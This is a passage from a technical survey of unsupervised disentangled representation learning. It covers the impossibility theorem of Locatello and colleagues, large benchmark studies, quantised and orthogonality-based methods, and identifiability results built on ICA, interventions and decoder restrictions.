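where pⱼ is the density of factor j and φ is the standard normal density. Both brackets are positive and Qᵢⱼ is not zero, so changing any factor changes every output.

Infinitely many matrices are suitable. Locatello and colleagues use Q = I − 2vvᵀ, where the first entry of v is √α, every other entry is √((1−α)/(d−1)), and α is any number between 0 and 0.5. For two normal factors, α ≈ 0.146 gives the rotated disc codes, except for their order and the sign of one code.

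Suppose position and brightness are uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is the disc's rotation. A disc with position 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has normal values 1.28 and 0, which rotate to 0.91 and 0.91, so its new codes are 0.82 and 0.82. If only the brightness changes, rising to 0.9, the new codes become 0.97 and 0.50. Both codes have changed, yet over the whole data set they are as uniform and independent as the true factors.

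Hyvärinen and Pajunen had described the same obstacle in 1999, in work on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA). ICA is a method for recovering statistically independent sources from observed mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear, this works as long as at most one source is normally distributed. If the mixing can be nonlinear, independent codes always exist but are far from unique. One can construct them by taking any variable as the first code and using the second variable's position in its distribution given the first as the second code. For a disc whose position A and brightness B have a correlation of 0.8, this gives the codes A and (B − 0.8A)/0.6, up to a rescaling of each. These codes are independent although the true factors are not, and starting from B gives a different pair. Locatello and colleagues consider their theorem new because it explicitly constructs alternatives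 in which every code depends on every factor.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what the data can determine, so a better training algorithm or a larger data set would not remove the limit. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as labelled data accumulate.

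Unsupervised methods may still succeed despite the theorem. It allows any mixing function, but real data come from particular processes, and the alternative explanations may be unnatural. In the uniform example, the second drawing program would have to unwarp its two inputs before placing the disc. A learning method biased towards simple decoders might therefore recover position and brightness. For the normally distributed disc, the alternative program needs only a rotation, so the bias would favour position and brightness less strongly.

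Locatello and colleagues conclude that separating factors from unlabelled data requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must select among solutions that fit equally well, and the data must be such that the selected solution is the true one. Extra information, such as labels for a few images, pairs of related images or the order of frames in a video, can also distinguish between these solutions. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

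### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods were good enough. They trained each of the six methods with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. For the β-VAE, for example, β ranged from 1 to 16. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten codes, and were trained for 300,000 steps.

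The four standard data sets were dSprites (white two-dimensional shapes), Shapes3D (simple rendered scenes), Cars3D (car models) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Each model received six scores: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, DCI disentanglement (D) and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity. In the 2020 journal version, Locatello and colleagues added the MPI3D photographs of a robot arm and the interventional robustness score (IRS), and trained more than 14,000 models in total.

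#### Methods, settings and luck

The score ranges of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues measured how much each choice mattered by predicting the scores from the method alone, and then from the method and regularisation strength together. The method explained 37% of the variance on average, and the combination explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which often led a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

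The averages hide large differences between data sets. The table averages their results over the six scores:

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

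The choice of method thus mattered a lot on SmallNORB and very little on Noisy-dSprites. These shares also depend on the six strengths tested, since a wider range would have made the settings look more important.

IRS behaved differently from the other scores. In the journal version's results, method and strength together explain about 90% of its variance on average. But IRS agreed poorly with the other scores, so a setting that reliably raises it may not improve them.

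#### Choosing a model without labels

If training depends so much on settings and luck, a user needs a way to recognise good models. Locatello and colleagues argue that the disentanglement scores should not be used for this, because computing them requires labels, and a user who has labels could train on them. Among the alternatives they tested, no regularisation strength was best across data sets, and quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation, had no consistent relation to the scores.

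They also tested whether good settings carry over from labelled data to new data. They picked a score, a data set and a seed at random, found the combination of method and strength that did best there, and compared a model trained with it from another seed against a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the selected setting did at least as well:

| Comparison made on | 2019 study | 2020 journal version |
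|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Ties count as wins here, so even a useless rule would win slightly more than 50% of the time. When both the score and the data set change, the advantage over guessing almost disappears. Settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but those data sets are nearly the same. Even with a perfect rule for choosing settings, the user would be unable to tell which random seeds had produced good results.

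#### Correlated means

The penalties reduced the dependence between the sampled codes. But researchers normally use the means μⱼ as the representation, and these were often strongly correlated. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a heavier penalty made the sampled codes less correlated and the means more correlated. Locatello and colleagues measured the dependence by fitting a normal distribution to the codes of 10,000 images and computing its total correlation.

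Inactive codes probably explain much of this result. Suppose a heavy penalty has nearly switched off two codes, so that their means each have a variance of 0.01 and their covariance is 0.009, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Sampling adds noise with a variance of about 0.99 to each code but doesn't change the covariance, so the correlation between the sampled codes is only 0.009. A penalty on the sampled codes is barely affected by this dependence. The explanation also fits the one clear exception, DIP-VAE-I, which holds the variance of the means near 1 and so keeps every code active. Its means had a low total correlation on all the data sets. DIP-VAE-II, which controls the variance of the sampled codes, had correlated means on dSprites.

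#### Agreement between the scores

All the scores except modularity ranked the models similarly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but they agreed less on the other data sets. The BetaVAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and MIG agreed most closely with D.

The second pairing is odd, because MIG measures compactness and D measures modularity. The hybrid scores in the journal version help explain it. When Locatello and colleagues applied all the reductions to the same matrix, MIG and SAP agreed closely with DCI completeness and less well with D, as the definitions would suggest. In ordinary use, the matrices are estimated in different ways, which obscures this pattern. The choice of estimate also affected which factors a model appeared to have entangled. In one model, the most entangled factors appeared to be object colour and object size when measured by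 tree-based importances, but viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information.

Two models of Shapes3D show that a single score can mislead. They looked about equally disentangled when Locatello and colleagues varied one code at a time and decoded the results, but the first had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while the second had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94. Locatello and colleagues recommend reducing the matrix with the DCI formula and, ideally, estimating it both from trees and from mutual information.

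#### Learning from few examples

Disentangled codes should let a learner learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest task available, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the factors from the codes. They defined a model's efficiency as its accuracy with 100 training examples divided by its accuracy with 10,000.

Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. They were more accurate on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but some of the scores may partly measure how much information the codes contain. On Shapes3D, models with a higher D or MIG were also more efficient when the learner was a set of trees. Trees should benefit from disentanglement because each split uses a single code.

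The efficiency measure can mislead, because a representation that is useless even with 10,000 examples can have a ratio near 1. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient for this reason. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the experiment was a weak test of what good disentanglement could do, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. In the journal version, they cite later studies that found benefits for abstract visual reasoning and fairness.

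#### Cautions and replies

Locatello and colleagues list several limits to their conclusions. The study used only images, most of them synthetic, that varied in a few independent, discrete and evenly distributed factors. They tested one architecture and varied only the regularisation strength, so a particular method might have done better with other settings. They also wrote all the methods and scores from scratch and sometimes departed from the originals. For example, they trained β-TCVAE with batches of 64 images instead of 2,048.

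One reply, proposed by Duan and colleagues in 2019, is to train models from several random seeds for each hyperparameter setting and prefer those whose codes match the codes from other seeds. Locatello and colleagues, who ran the original study, welcomed this as a possible way to select models without labels. The method assumes that entangled solutions vary more between runs than disentangled ones do, which is itself an inductive bias.

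Hsu and colleagues object to the study's estimating mutual information by sorting codes into bins, because the result depends heavily on the bins. They also note that the study left the trees used to compute D at their default settings. These choices could have added noise to the comparison of methods, but they don't affect the theorem. Hsu and colleagues accept the theorem and responded by looking for a stronger inductive bias.

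### Quantised codes

That bias is latent quantisation. In the quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE) of Hsu and colleagues, each code can take only ten values, which the network learns during training. The model rounds the encoder's output for each code to the nearest allowed value before passing it to the decoder. A high weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights, favours simple encoders and decoders. The idea is that a network with so few values to combine will give each of them a consistent meaning.

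Counting values suggests why quantisation can help. If a disc has ten equally spaced positions and ten brightness levels, codes aligned with these factors need ten values each. The sum of position and brightness takes 19 values, so it doesn't fit in a code limited to ten. But quantisation alone can't rule out every code that mixes the factors. The difference between position and brightness, counted modulo ten, takes only ten values and is independent of brightness, so a code for this difference and a code for brightness would fit the grid perfectly. A preference for simple decoders has to exclude this pair.

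Both ingredients improved modularity in the experiments. On four data sets, QLAE had a mean InfoM, the modularity score of Hsu and colleagues, of 0.76. This fell to 0.63 without the high weight decay and to 0.68 when all the codes shared one set of values. Adding quantisation and weight decay to InfoGAN, which learns to generate images from codes instead of reconstructing given images, raised its mean InfoM from 0.50 to 0.63.

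More recent figures come from Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, who retrained several methods on the same data sets. Their own method, HRR, represents an image as a sum of long vectors. Each of these combines a fixed random vector, which acts as a label for a slot, with one of a limited set of learned values. The decoder can recover the values because random vectors of high dimension are almost perpendicular to one another. The table gives InfoM from both studies:

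| Method | All four data sets, 2023 | All four data sets, 2026 | Shapes3D, 2023 | Shapes3D, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| VQ-VAE (quantised vectors) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| HRR | – | 0.68 | – | 0.85 |

QLAE beat the older VAEs in both studies, but its average lead over the β-VAE shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. Hsu and colleagues used twice as many codes as factors, while Velasquez Olivera and colleagues used one and a half times as many. The β-VAE also did much worse on other properties in the newer study. On MPI3D, its explicitness (InfoE) was 0.23, compared with 0.71 in 2023. HRR's lead of 0.03 over QLAE is therefore modest.

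The gains also vary by data set. On Falcor3D, a set of rendered indoor scenes, the β-VAE matched QLAE in 2023 and was slightly ahead of both QLAE and HRR in 2026. On the MPI3D photographs, the best InfoM score was 0.62 in 2023 (quantised InfoGAN) and 0.56 in 2026 (QLAE). Both scores are far below the best ones on Shapes3D, which has simple scenes.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues prove that the values recovered from different slots are nearly independent, given the image, when the vectors are long enough. They offer this as a partial explanation of why HRR disentangles, and leave a connection to identifiability for future work. Independence can't be the full explanation, because the rotated disc codes are independent too.

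Both studies also tried several settings for each method and data set and kept the best, apparently judged by disentanglement scores, which use labels. Although training used no labels, the figures therefore show what these methods can achieve when labels are available for tuning. A user without labels should expect worse results.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines quantisation to a fixed grid of values with two older ideas, a penalty on total correlation and a penalty on the decoder's mixed derivatives, which measure how far the effect of one code depends on the value of another. Adding the existing versions of these penalties together worked badly, partly because a network could reduce the derivative penalty by rescaling its codes, without changing how they interact. Tripod normalises the derivative penalty to prevent this and uses a simpler estimate of total correlation.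 It had a mean InfoM of 0.78, InfoC (compactness) of 0.59 and InfoE (explicitness) of 0.90, compared with 0.76, 0.50 and 0.84 in the QLAE study, so the improvement was mainly in compactness and explicitness.

Researchers disagree about whether each code should have its own set of values. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, argue for a shared set, because a fixed number of values per code may be too few for orientation and too many for shape. They add a penalty on total correlation to keep the codes apart, and report scores close to or better than earlier methods, including QLAE. Separate sets worked better in the QLAE experiments, but those experiments had no such penalty, so the two results are compatible.

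Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why quantisation works so well. They also worry that the benchmarks may favour it, because their factors are discrete and their images almost free of noise, as the method assumes. QLAE can represent a factor with up to 40 values by spreading it over several codes, but it is not known whether QLAE would keep its advantage with continuous factors.

Some newer methods start from an explicit assumption about the data. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) favours models in which each code influences only a few parts of the observation. Adding this preference to an existing image generator made it possible to transfer the floor or wall colour from one Shapes3D image to another without altering the rest. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) presents Cliff, which relies on abrupt jumps in the probability density of the factors. The theory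 behind Cliff guarantees recovery of only a coarse version of each factor, such as which of several intervals its value falls in. On Shapes3D, where the jumps are not pronounced, Cliff still helped separate the factors, but its completeness and informativeness scores were not high.

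## What extra assumptions make the factors identifiable?

Assuming that the factors are statistically independent still leaves infinitely many solutions that mix them, and unlabelled data alone cannot rule these out. A theorem that guarantees recovery of the factors therefore needs a further assumption that these solutions violate. This assumption may concern the distribution of the factors, how researchers collect the data, or the mixing function. The oldest results assume that the mixing function is linear.

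### Linear mixing

Linear ICA assumes that every observation is a weighted sum of independent sources, x = Ms, where the matrix M is unknown. The usual procedure first whitens the observations, which means transforming them linearly into uncorrelated codes with variance 1. Any two whitened versions of the same data differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the second step is to find the right rotation.

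ICA finds it by looking for codes whose distributions are as far from normal as possible. One measure of this is the excess kurtosis κ, which for a code c with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[c⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. If A and B are independent with variance 1, the code c = A cos θ + B sin θ has

κ(c) = κ(A) cos⁴θ + κ(B) sin⁴θ.

If both sources are uniform, κ(c) is −1.2 when c equals A or B and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so the true axes are where kurtosis is farthest from zero. If both are normal, κ(c) is 0 at every angle, and the data contain no information about the axes. If only B is normal, κ(c) = −1.2 cos⁴θ, which is still farthest from zero at A, and B is the perpendicular direction. This is why ICA can recover the sources if one is normal, but not if both are. Some non-normal distributions also have zero kurtosis, so practical methods often use other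 measures.

Comon proved the general result in 1994 that if at most one source is normal, the sources are determined up to their order and scale. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) restates this result and adds that if the data did not arise from linear mixing, there may be no linear decomposition into independent components.

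If the mixing is nonlinear, non-normal sources are not enough, because curved transformations can mix them and still return independent codes.

### Time segments and auxiliary variables

One solution is to use data in which the distribution of the factors changes. Suppose a recording of the disc has several segments. Position and brightness are independent within each segment, but position varies more in some segments and brightness in others. The rotated codes are then correlated in any segment where the two variances differ, so requiring independence in every segment rules them out.

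Nonlinear mixtures require more segments. The log-density of an observation is the log-density of its factors minus a term for how much the mixing function stretches volumes. The mixing function is the same in every segment, so this term cancels when we compare segment u with segment 0:

log p_u(x) − log p_0(x) = Σᵢ [log pᵢ(zᵢ | u) − log pᵢ(zᵢ | 0)].

If the factors are normal within each segment, each bracket is a weighted sum of zᵢ and zᵢ², plus a constant. With d factors, there are 2d terms zᵢ and zᵢ², so 2d + 1 sufficiently different segments determine them up to a linear transformation. For any alternative code ĉ, both ĉ and ĉ² must then be linear in these terms. If ĉ contained both z₁ and z₂, its square would contain the product z₁z₂, which is not one of the terms. Each code therefore depends on a single factor.

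Hyvärinen and Morioka's time-contrastive learning uses time segments in this way, and the identifiable VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues uses any observed auxiliary variable, such as location or temperature. Both methods require knowing which group each observation belongs to. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) confirms that normal factors require more than 2d segments or groups.

Wu shows that the group labels need not be observed if the decoder is piecewise affine, as networks of ReLU units are. Such a decoder divides the space of codes into regions and applies a different affine rule in each. The factors follow a mixture of normal distributions, whose components act as the groups. In place of labels, the theorem imposes conditions on the decoder's regions and their boundaries. It also requires, among other things, that no affine change of coordinates maps the mixture onto itself. A single normal distribution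 always violates this requirement because it can be rotated, but two components are generally enough to meet it. The factors' distribution and the decoder are then identifiable up to one affine map. That map reduces to reordering, rescaling and shifting only if the factors are also independent within each component.

### Paired samples and interventions

Pairs of related observations provide another kind of information. If two images show the disc in the same place at different brightness, the aligned code for position stays the same, but both rotated codes change. A learner that assumes most factors agree within each pair can therefore rule out the rotation, even without labels showing which factors agree.

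The guarantee depends on which factors change together. If brightness and size always change within a pair and position never does, the pairs can be used to separate position from the other two, but not brightness from size. Matthes and colleagues cite several results showing that whole blocks of factors can be recovered this way, including one that uses data augmentation to separate an image's content from its style.

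Causal representation learning allows the factors to influence one another. For example, if a lamp stands to the right of the disc, the disc tends to be brighter when it is further right. An intervention changes how one factor responds to its causes. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft interventions, which change the relation, from hard interventions, which remove it. Dimming the lamp is a soft intervention, while drawing the disc's brightness at random regardless of its position is a hard one.

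Hard interventions help for much the same reason as time segments. Take two of them on brightness B, which draw it from distributions q and q̄. Nothing else differs between the two data sets, so the difference of their log-densities is

log q(B) − log q̄(B).

This quantity can be estimated from images and depends only on brightness. The difference between data from a soft intervention and undisturbed data generally depends on position as well, because position still affects brightness.

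The strongest results for general nonlinear mixing recover each factor up to an invertible change of its values. According to Acartürk and colleagues' summary, these results require a pair of hard interventions on every factor, each affecting only that factor, with sufficiently different distributions. They also assume independent samples and a known number of factors. Many experiments violate at least one of these conditions. For instance, a robot's video frames are not independent, and moving one joint may move others.

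Acartürk and colleagues therefore aim to recover only the block of factors that the interventions affect. They require that every cause of a factor in the block also belongs to the block, and that the differences between data sets span as many directions as the block has factors. The interventions may be soft and affect several unknown factors at once. However, factors inside the block can remain mixed with one another. In the lamp example, interventions on brightness alone don't meet the first condition, because position is a cause of brightness and lies outside the block.

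### Mixing functions that preserve distances or angles

The second group of results restricts the mixing function g through its Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives whose i-th column Jᵢ describes how the image changes when factor i increases slightly.

The strictest restriction is local isometry, under which the columns of J are perpendicular and have length 1. Small steps of equal size in the factors then change the image equally, whatever their direction. If two isometric decoders generate the same images, the map between their codes also preserves distances, so it can only be a rotation, reflection or shift. Linear ICA can then find the rotation. Horan, Richardson and Weiss proposed combining isometry with linear ICA in 2021, according to Nelson and colleagues. Both parts are necessary. Matthes and colleagues note that without an assumption about the factors' distribution, isometry identifies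 them only up to an affine map.

Nelson and colleagues describe a simple image that behaves like this, up to a constant scale. When a white square moves slightly to the right, a strip of pixels at one edge turns white and an equal strip at the other turns black. The strips have the same area wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, the property fails, because a larger square changes more pixels when it moves.

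A weaker restriction requires the columns of J to be perpendicular but allows them to have any length, which can vary from place to place. Our disc meets this condition. Moving it to the right brightens its right edge and dims its left edge equally, while increasing its brightness brightens both edges by the same amount. If we multiply these two changes pixel by pixel and add up the products, the sum is zero.

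Orthogonality can rule out rotations that independence cannot. Suppose a unit change in position changes the image by s₁ and a unit change in brightness changes it by s₂, both measured as distances between lists of pixel values. After a rotation of the codes by an angle θ, the inner product of the new columns has size

|s₁² − s₂²| · |sin θ cos θ|.

The inner product of the two columns is zero for every rotation if s₁ = s₂. If s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the 45-degree rotation gives two columns of length √5 with an inner product of 4, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees instead of 90. The unequal stretching distinguishes the original axes, even though the factors are normal.

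By contrast, requiring factors to have perpendicular effects on the image does not identify the disc's horizontal and vertical positions. Moving the disc a given distance changes the image by the same amount in either direction, so positions measured along the diagonals also have perpendicular effects. Only the distribution of positions can then distinguish the horizontal and vertical factors from the diagonal ones.

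*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that the factors can be recovered, up to reordering them and transforming each one separately, in two cases where the map from factors to data has an orthogonal Jacobian. In the first case, the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed. In the second, the factors may be dependent, but every combination of values in their ranges must be possible. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain combines high altitude with warmth.

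This second condition is needed because orthogonality alone allows too many coordinate systems. A ball's position on a field can be described by its horizontal and vertical position or by its distance and angle from a fixed point, and in both pairs the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions. On a rectangular field, all combinations of horizontal and vertical position occur, but the largest distance is possible only at certain angles. On a field shaped like a section of a curved running track, distance and angle would meet the condition instead, so which quantities count as factors depends on the shape of the data.

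The proof for dependent factors compares two models of the same images:

1. The map between their codes has a Jacobian of the form D₁⁻¹RD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is orthogonal.
2. After rescaling, the codes of both models fill a box. The map sends edges of one box to edges of the other, which forces R to be a permutation, up to signs, along every edge.
3. All directions meet at a corner, so R does not change there when any one code varies. A further assumption then prevents R from changing when several vary together.
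4. All the functions are analytic, so an R that is constant near the corner is constant everywhere. Each code therefore depends on one factor.

The proof depends on the assumption in the third step, though it receives less attention than the other two. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* justifies it by arguing that a change that can be attributed only to several factors together would belong to none of them.

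The experiments used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained to assign high probability to the data. To encourage orthogonality, one adds the penalty

Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |J|,

where |J| is the factor by which J scales volumes. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns are perpendicular. In the example with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, it is log 3 − log 3 = 0 for the aligned codes and log 5 − log 3 ≈ 0.51 for the rotated ones. Over 720 models with three, six or nine factors, flows without the penalty fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, while flows with it often came close to perfect recovery. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. All the data came from mixing functions built to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment tests the method but not whether real images are like this.

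### Why VAEs sometimes align with the factors

The same unequal stretching explains how VAE training can favor aligned codes even though rotating the codes doesn't change the prior. A VAE adds independent noise to each code. It performs better when it adds little noise to codes where a small error would spoil the image, and more to codes that hardly affect the image.

A linear decoder with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1 makes the preference explicit. If the pixel noise has variance 1, noise of variance σⱼ² in code j costs ½σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖² in reconstruction and ½(σⱼ² − log σⱼ²) in the divergence from the prior, leaving out constants. The best choice is σⱼ² = 1/(1 + ‖Jⱼ‖²). Apart from terms that rotation doesn't affect, the remaining cost is

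½ Σⱼ log(1 + ‖Jⱼ‖²).

For the aligned codes this is ½(log 10 + log 2) ≈ 1.50. Each rotated code has ‖Jⱼ‖² = 5, so the value rises to log 6 ≈ 1.79. The rotated codes are worse because both are equally sensitive to error, and the VAE can no longer give position and brightness different amounts of noise. If s₁ = s₂, the two values are equal and the preference for aligned codes disappears.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tested this explanation by replacing the independent noise of a β-VAE with a flexible distribution whose noise can be correlated across codes. The pressure towards independent codes stayed in place. The table gives averages over ten seeds for DCI disentanglement (D) and the mutual information gap (MIG):

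| Data set | Score | Independent noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | D | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Shapes3D | D | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |

All four scores fell by more than 45%, which is good evidence that the form of the noise matters. VAEs are still unreliable with independent noise, since D on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds and the average on dSprites was low. If the explanation is right, VAEs should also fail on factors that stretch the image equally.

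### Factors that act on different pixels

Matthes and colleagues restrict the mixing function in another way, by looking at which parts of an observation each factor affects. They define several types of mechanistic independence:

| Type | Requirement | Where it fails in images |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| M | Affected pixels may overlap, but neither factor's set contains the other's | An object visible only in its reflection |
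| S | Describing the image's changes takes the fewest non-zero derivatives when the axes match the factors | Possible only if more than half the affected pixels are shared, when each object has one factor |
| H₂ | The image is a sum of separate contributions from the factors | Most occlusions, shadows and reflections |

Type D requires that different blocks of codes affect different pixels. Suppose one factor moves an object on the left of the image and another moves an object on the right. A code that mixes the factors changes pixels on both sides, so two such codes in different blocks would affect the same pixels and violate the requirement. A learned decoder that meets the requirement and has as many blocks as there are factors must therefore represent the two objects in separate blocks. Type S extends this reasoning to factors with moderate overlap, where any mixing still increases the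 number of non-zero derivatives.

The guarantees hold for almost any distribution of factors, but they allow any invertible mixing of the codes within a block. Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller parts that are independent in the chosen sense. Otherwise a learner could recombine those parts. Types M and H₂ need additional technical conditions.

None of the four types separates the position of our disc from its brightness. The pixels that change with position are at the disc's edge, and they are a subset of those that change with brightness. The image is also not a sum of one contribution from each factor, because moving a brighter disc changes the image more. These criteria are better suited to separating objects, with each disc's position and brightness in one block, whereas an orthogonal Jacobian can separate the properties of a single object.

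Type S is intractable to optimise directly, so Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders with a simpler penalty on pairs of blocks that affect the same output. This method worked reliably on synthetic data with little overlap, but training was more likely to end in a poor solution as the overlap grew.

### Stable representations and true ones

A theorem can promise two different things, and Nelson and colleagues give them separate names. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same codes, up to an allowed transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the codes also match the factors that generated the data. For two optimal encoders f and f′, true factors u and an allowed transformation h, the conditions are

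- **statistical:** ‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε
- **structural:** ‖h ∘ f − u‖ ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε allows for representations that agree only approximately. Fitted models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, with enough data, every linear regression fit to curved data gives the same straight line, even though the true relation is not a line.

Their main theorem bounds ε for codes that pass through a nonlinear decoder. It assumes that training determines the network's outputs and that the decoder distorts small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. Two runs then give the same codes up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

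ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c_D and Δ are constants that do not depend on the decoder. In words, the less the decoder distorts distances, the more closely separate training runs must agree. The reason is that one can pass from one run's codes to the shared output and back to the other run's codes. If neither step distorts distances much, the combined map is close to a rigid motion.

The square root makes the bound rather loose. ε is 0 with no distortion, but it is already 0.14 c_DΔ at 1% distortion and 0.46 c_DΔ at 10%. The theorem does not require perfect reconstruction or any particular process behind the data, because it guarantees only agreement between runs.

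Applying ICA to the codes then removes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the components undetermined. The new error is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the codes' covariance and the ICA method. In practice, ICA removes part of the ambiguity. For two separately trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, the mismatch was 0.38 of the codes' overall spread after the best reordering, 0.31 after ICA and 0.21 after the best rigid transformation. Finding the best rigid transformation requires both models' codes for the same images.

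Nelson and colleagues need more assumptions to show that learned representations recover the true factors, as well as agree with each other. The true factors must be independent and non-normal, the true mixing function must also distort distances only slightly, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly.

Work on face photographs shows how far the two kinds of identifiability can diverge. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, trained normalizing flows with the orthogonality penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They estimated the penalty from one randomly chosen column at a time, which made training only 2.5 times as slow as for an ordinary flow. They counted a feature as stable if its effect on the image had an average squared cosine of at least 0.5 with that of its match in another run. They also measured how well features separated the portraits'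 labelled attributes:

| Method | Stable features per pair of runs | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, strong penalty | 121 | 0.72 |
| Flow, weak penalty | 25 | 1.00 |
| Flow, no penalty | 0 | 0.00 |
| FactorVAE | 16 | 0.72 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 0.46 |
| Principal component analysis | 653 | 0.52 |

With longer training, the strong penalty gave 154 stable features. The flows' lead over the VAEs comes partly from capacity, since the flows had 2,352 codes and the VAEs had only 32. But the penalty itself clearly has an effect, because the ordinary flow reproduced nothing.

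The more stable methods did not always match the attributes better. Principal component analysis was by far the most stable method but had a lower attribute score than FactorVAE, and the weaker penalty scored higher than the stronger one. On images with known factors, the strongly penalised flow had a D of 0.52 on Shapes3D, above the VAEs, but only 0.07 on dSprites, where β-TCVAE reached 0.25. Galperin and Köthe aim only for statistical identifiability, because nobody knows the true process behind natural images.

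### ICA on an ordinary autoencoder

The theory of Nelson and colleagues leads to a simple recipe. Train an ordinary autoencoder with weight decay, which limits how strongly the decoder can distort distances, then whiten its codes and apply linear ICA. They followed the protocol of Hsu and colleagues on four image data sets and took the VAE results from that study:

| Method | InfoM (modularity) | InfoE (explicitness) | InfoC (compactness) |
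|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

A rotation found after training thus did more for modularity than the specialised penalties. The comparison omits the quantised autoencoder QLAE, which had an InfoM of 0.76 in the study by Hsu and colleagues, so the recipe does not reach the best known results. The gains also differ between data sets, with InfoM rising from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D, the one set of real photographs. As in the earlier study, labels guided the choice of settings.

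The second application uses microscope images of cells. Biologists switch off a gene, stain the cells and look for changes, but images also differ between plates and laboratories for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues took codes from OpenPhenom, a large network trained to fill in hidden parts of such images. For each of six genes, they trained decision trees to distinguish altered cells from 22,062 controls on 80% of the plates and tested them on the rest. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, for three of the genes:

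| Gene | Original codes | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA did best for all six genes, but beat whitening alone by only 0.004 to 0.025. Rotations neither add nor remove information, so the gain must come from arranging it to suit trees, which split on one code at a time. ICA also concentrated the useful information. Predictions from the most important quarter of the codes had an area 39% larger than predictions from the rest, compared with 33% after whitening alone and 16% for the original codes.

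These results support the claim that ICA helps a classifier ignore technical variation on new plates. They can't show that individual codes correspond to biological factors, because nobody has a list of the true factors to compare the codes with.

### Can the assumptions be checked?

Researchers disagree about how much these theorems change the outlook for unsupervised learning. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that orthogonal effects are part of what makes something a factor, and that its results challenge the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Nelson and colleagues make a similar but more cautious case, describing their condition on the decoder as mild and pointing out that common training techniques already push networks towards it.

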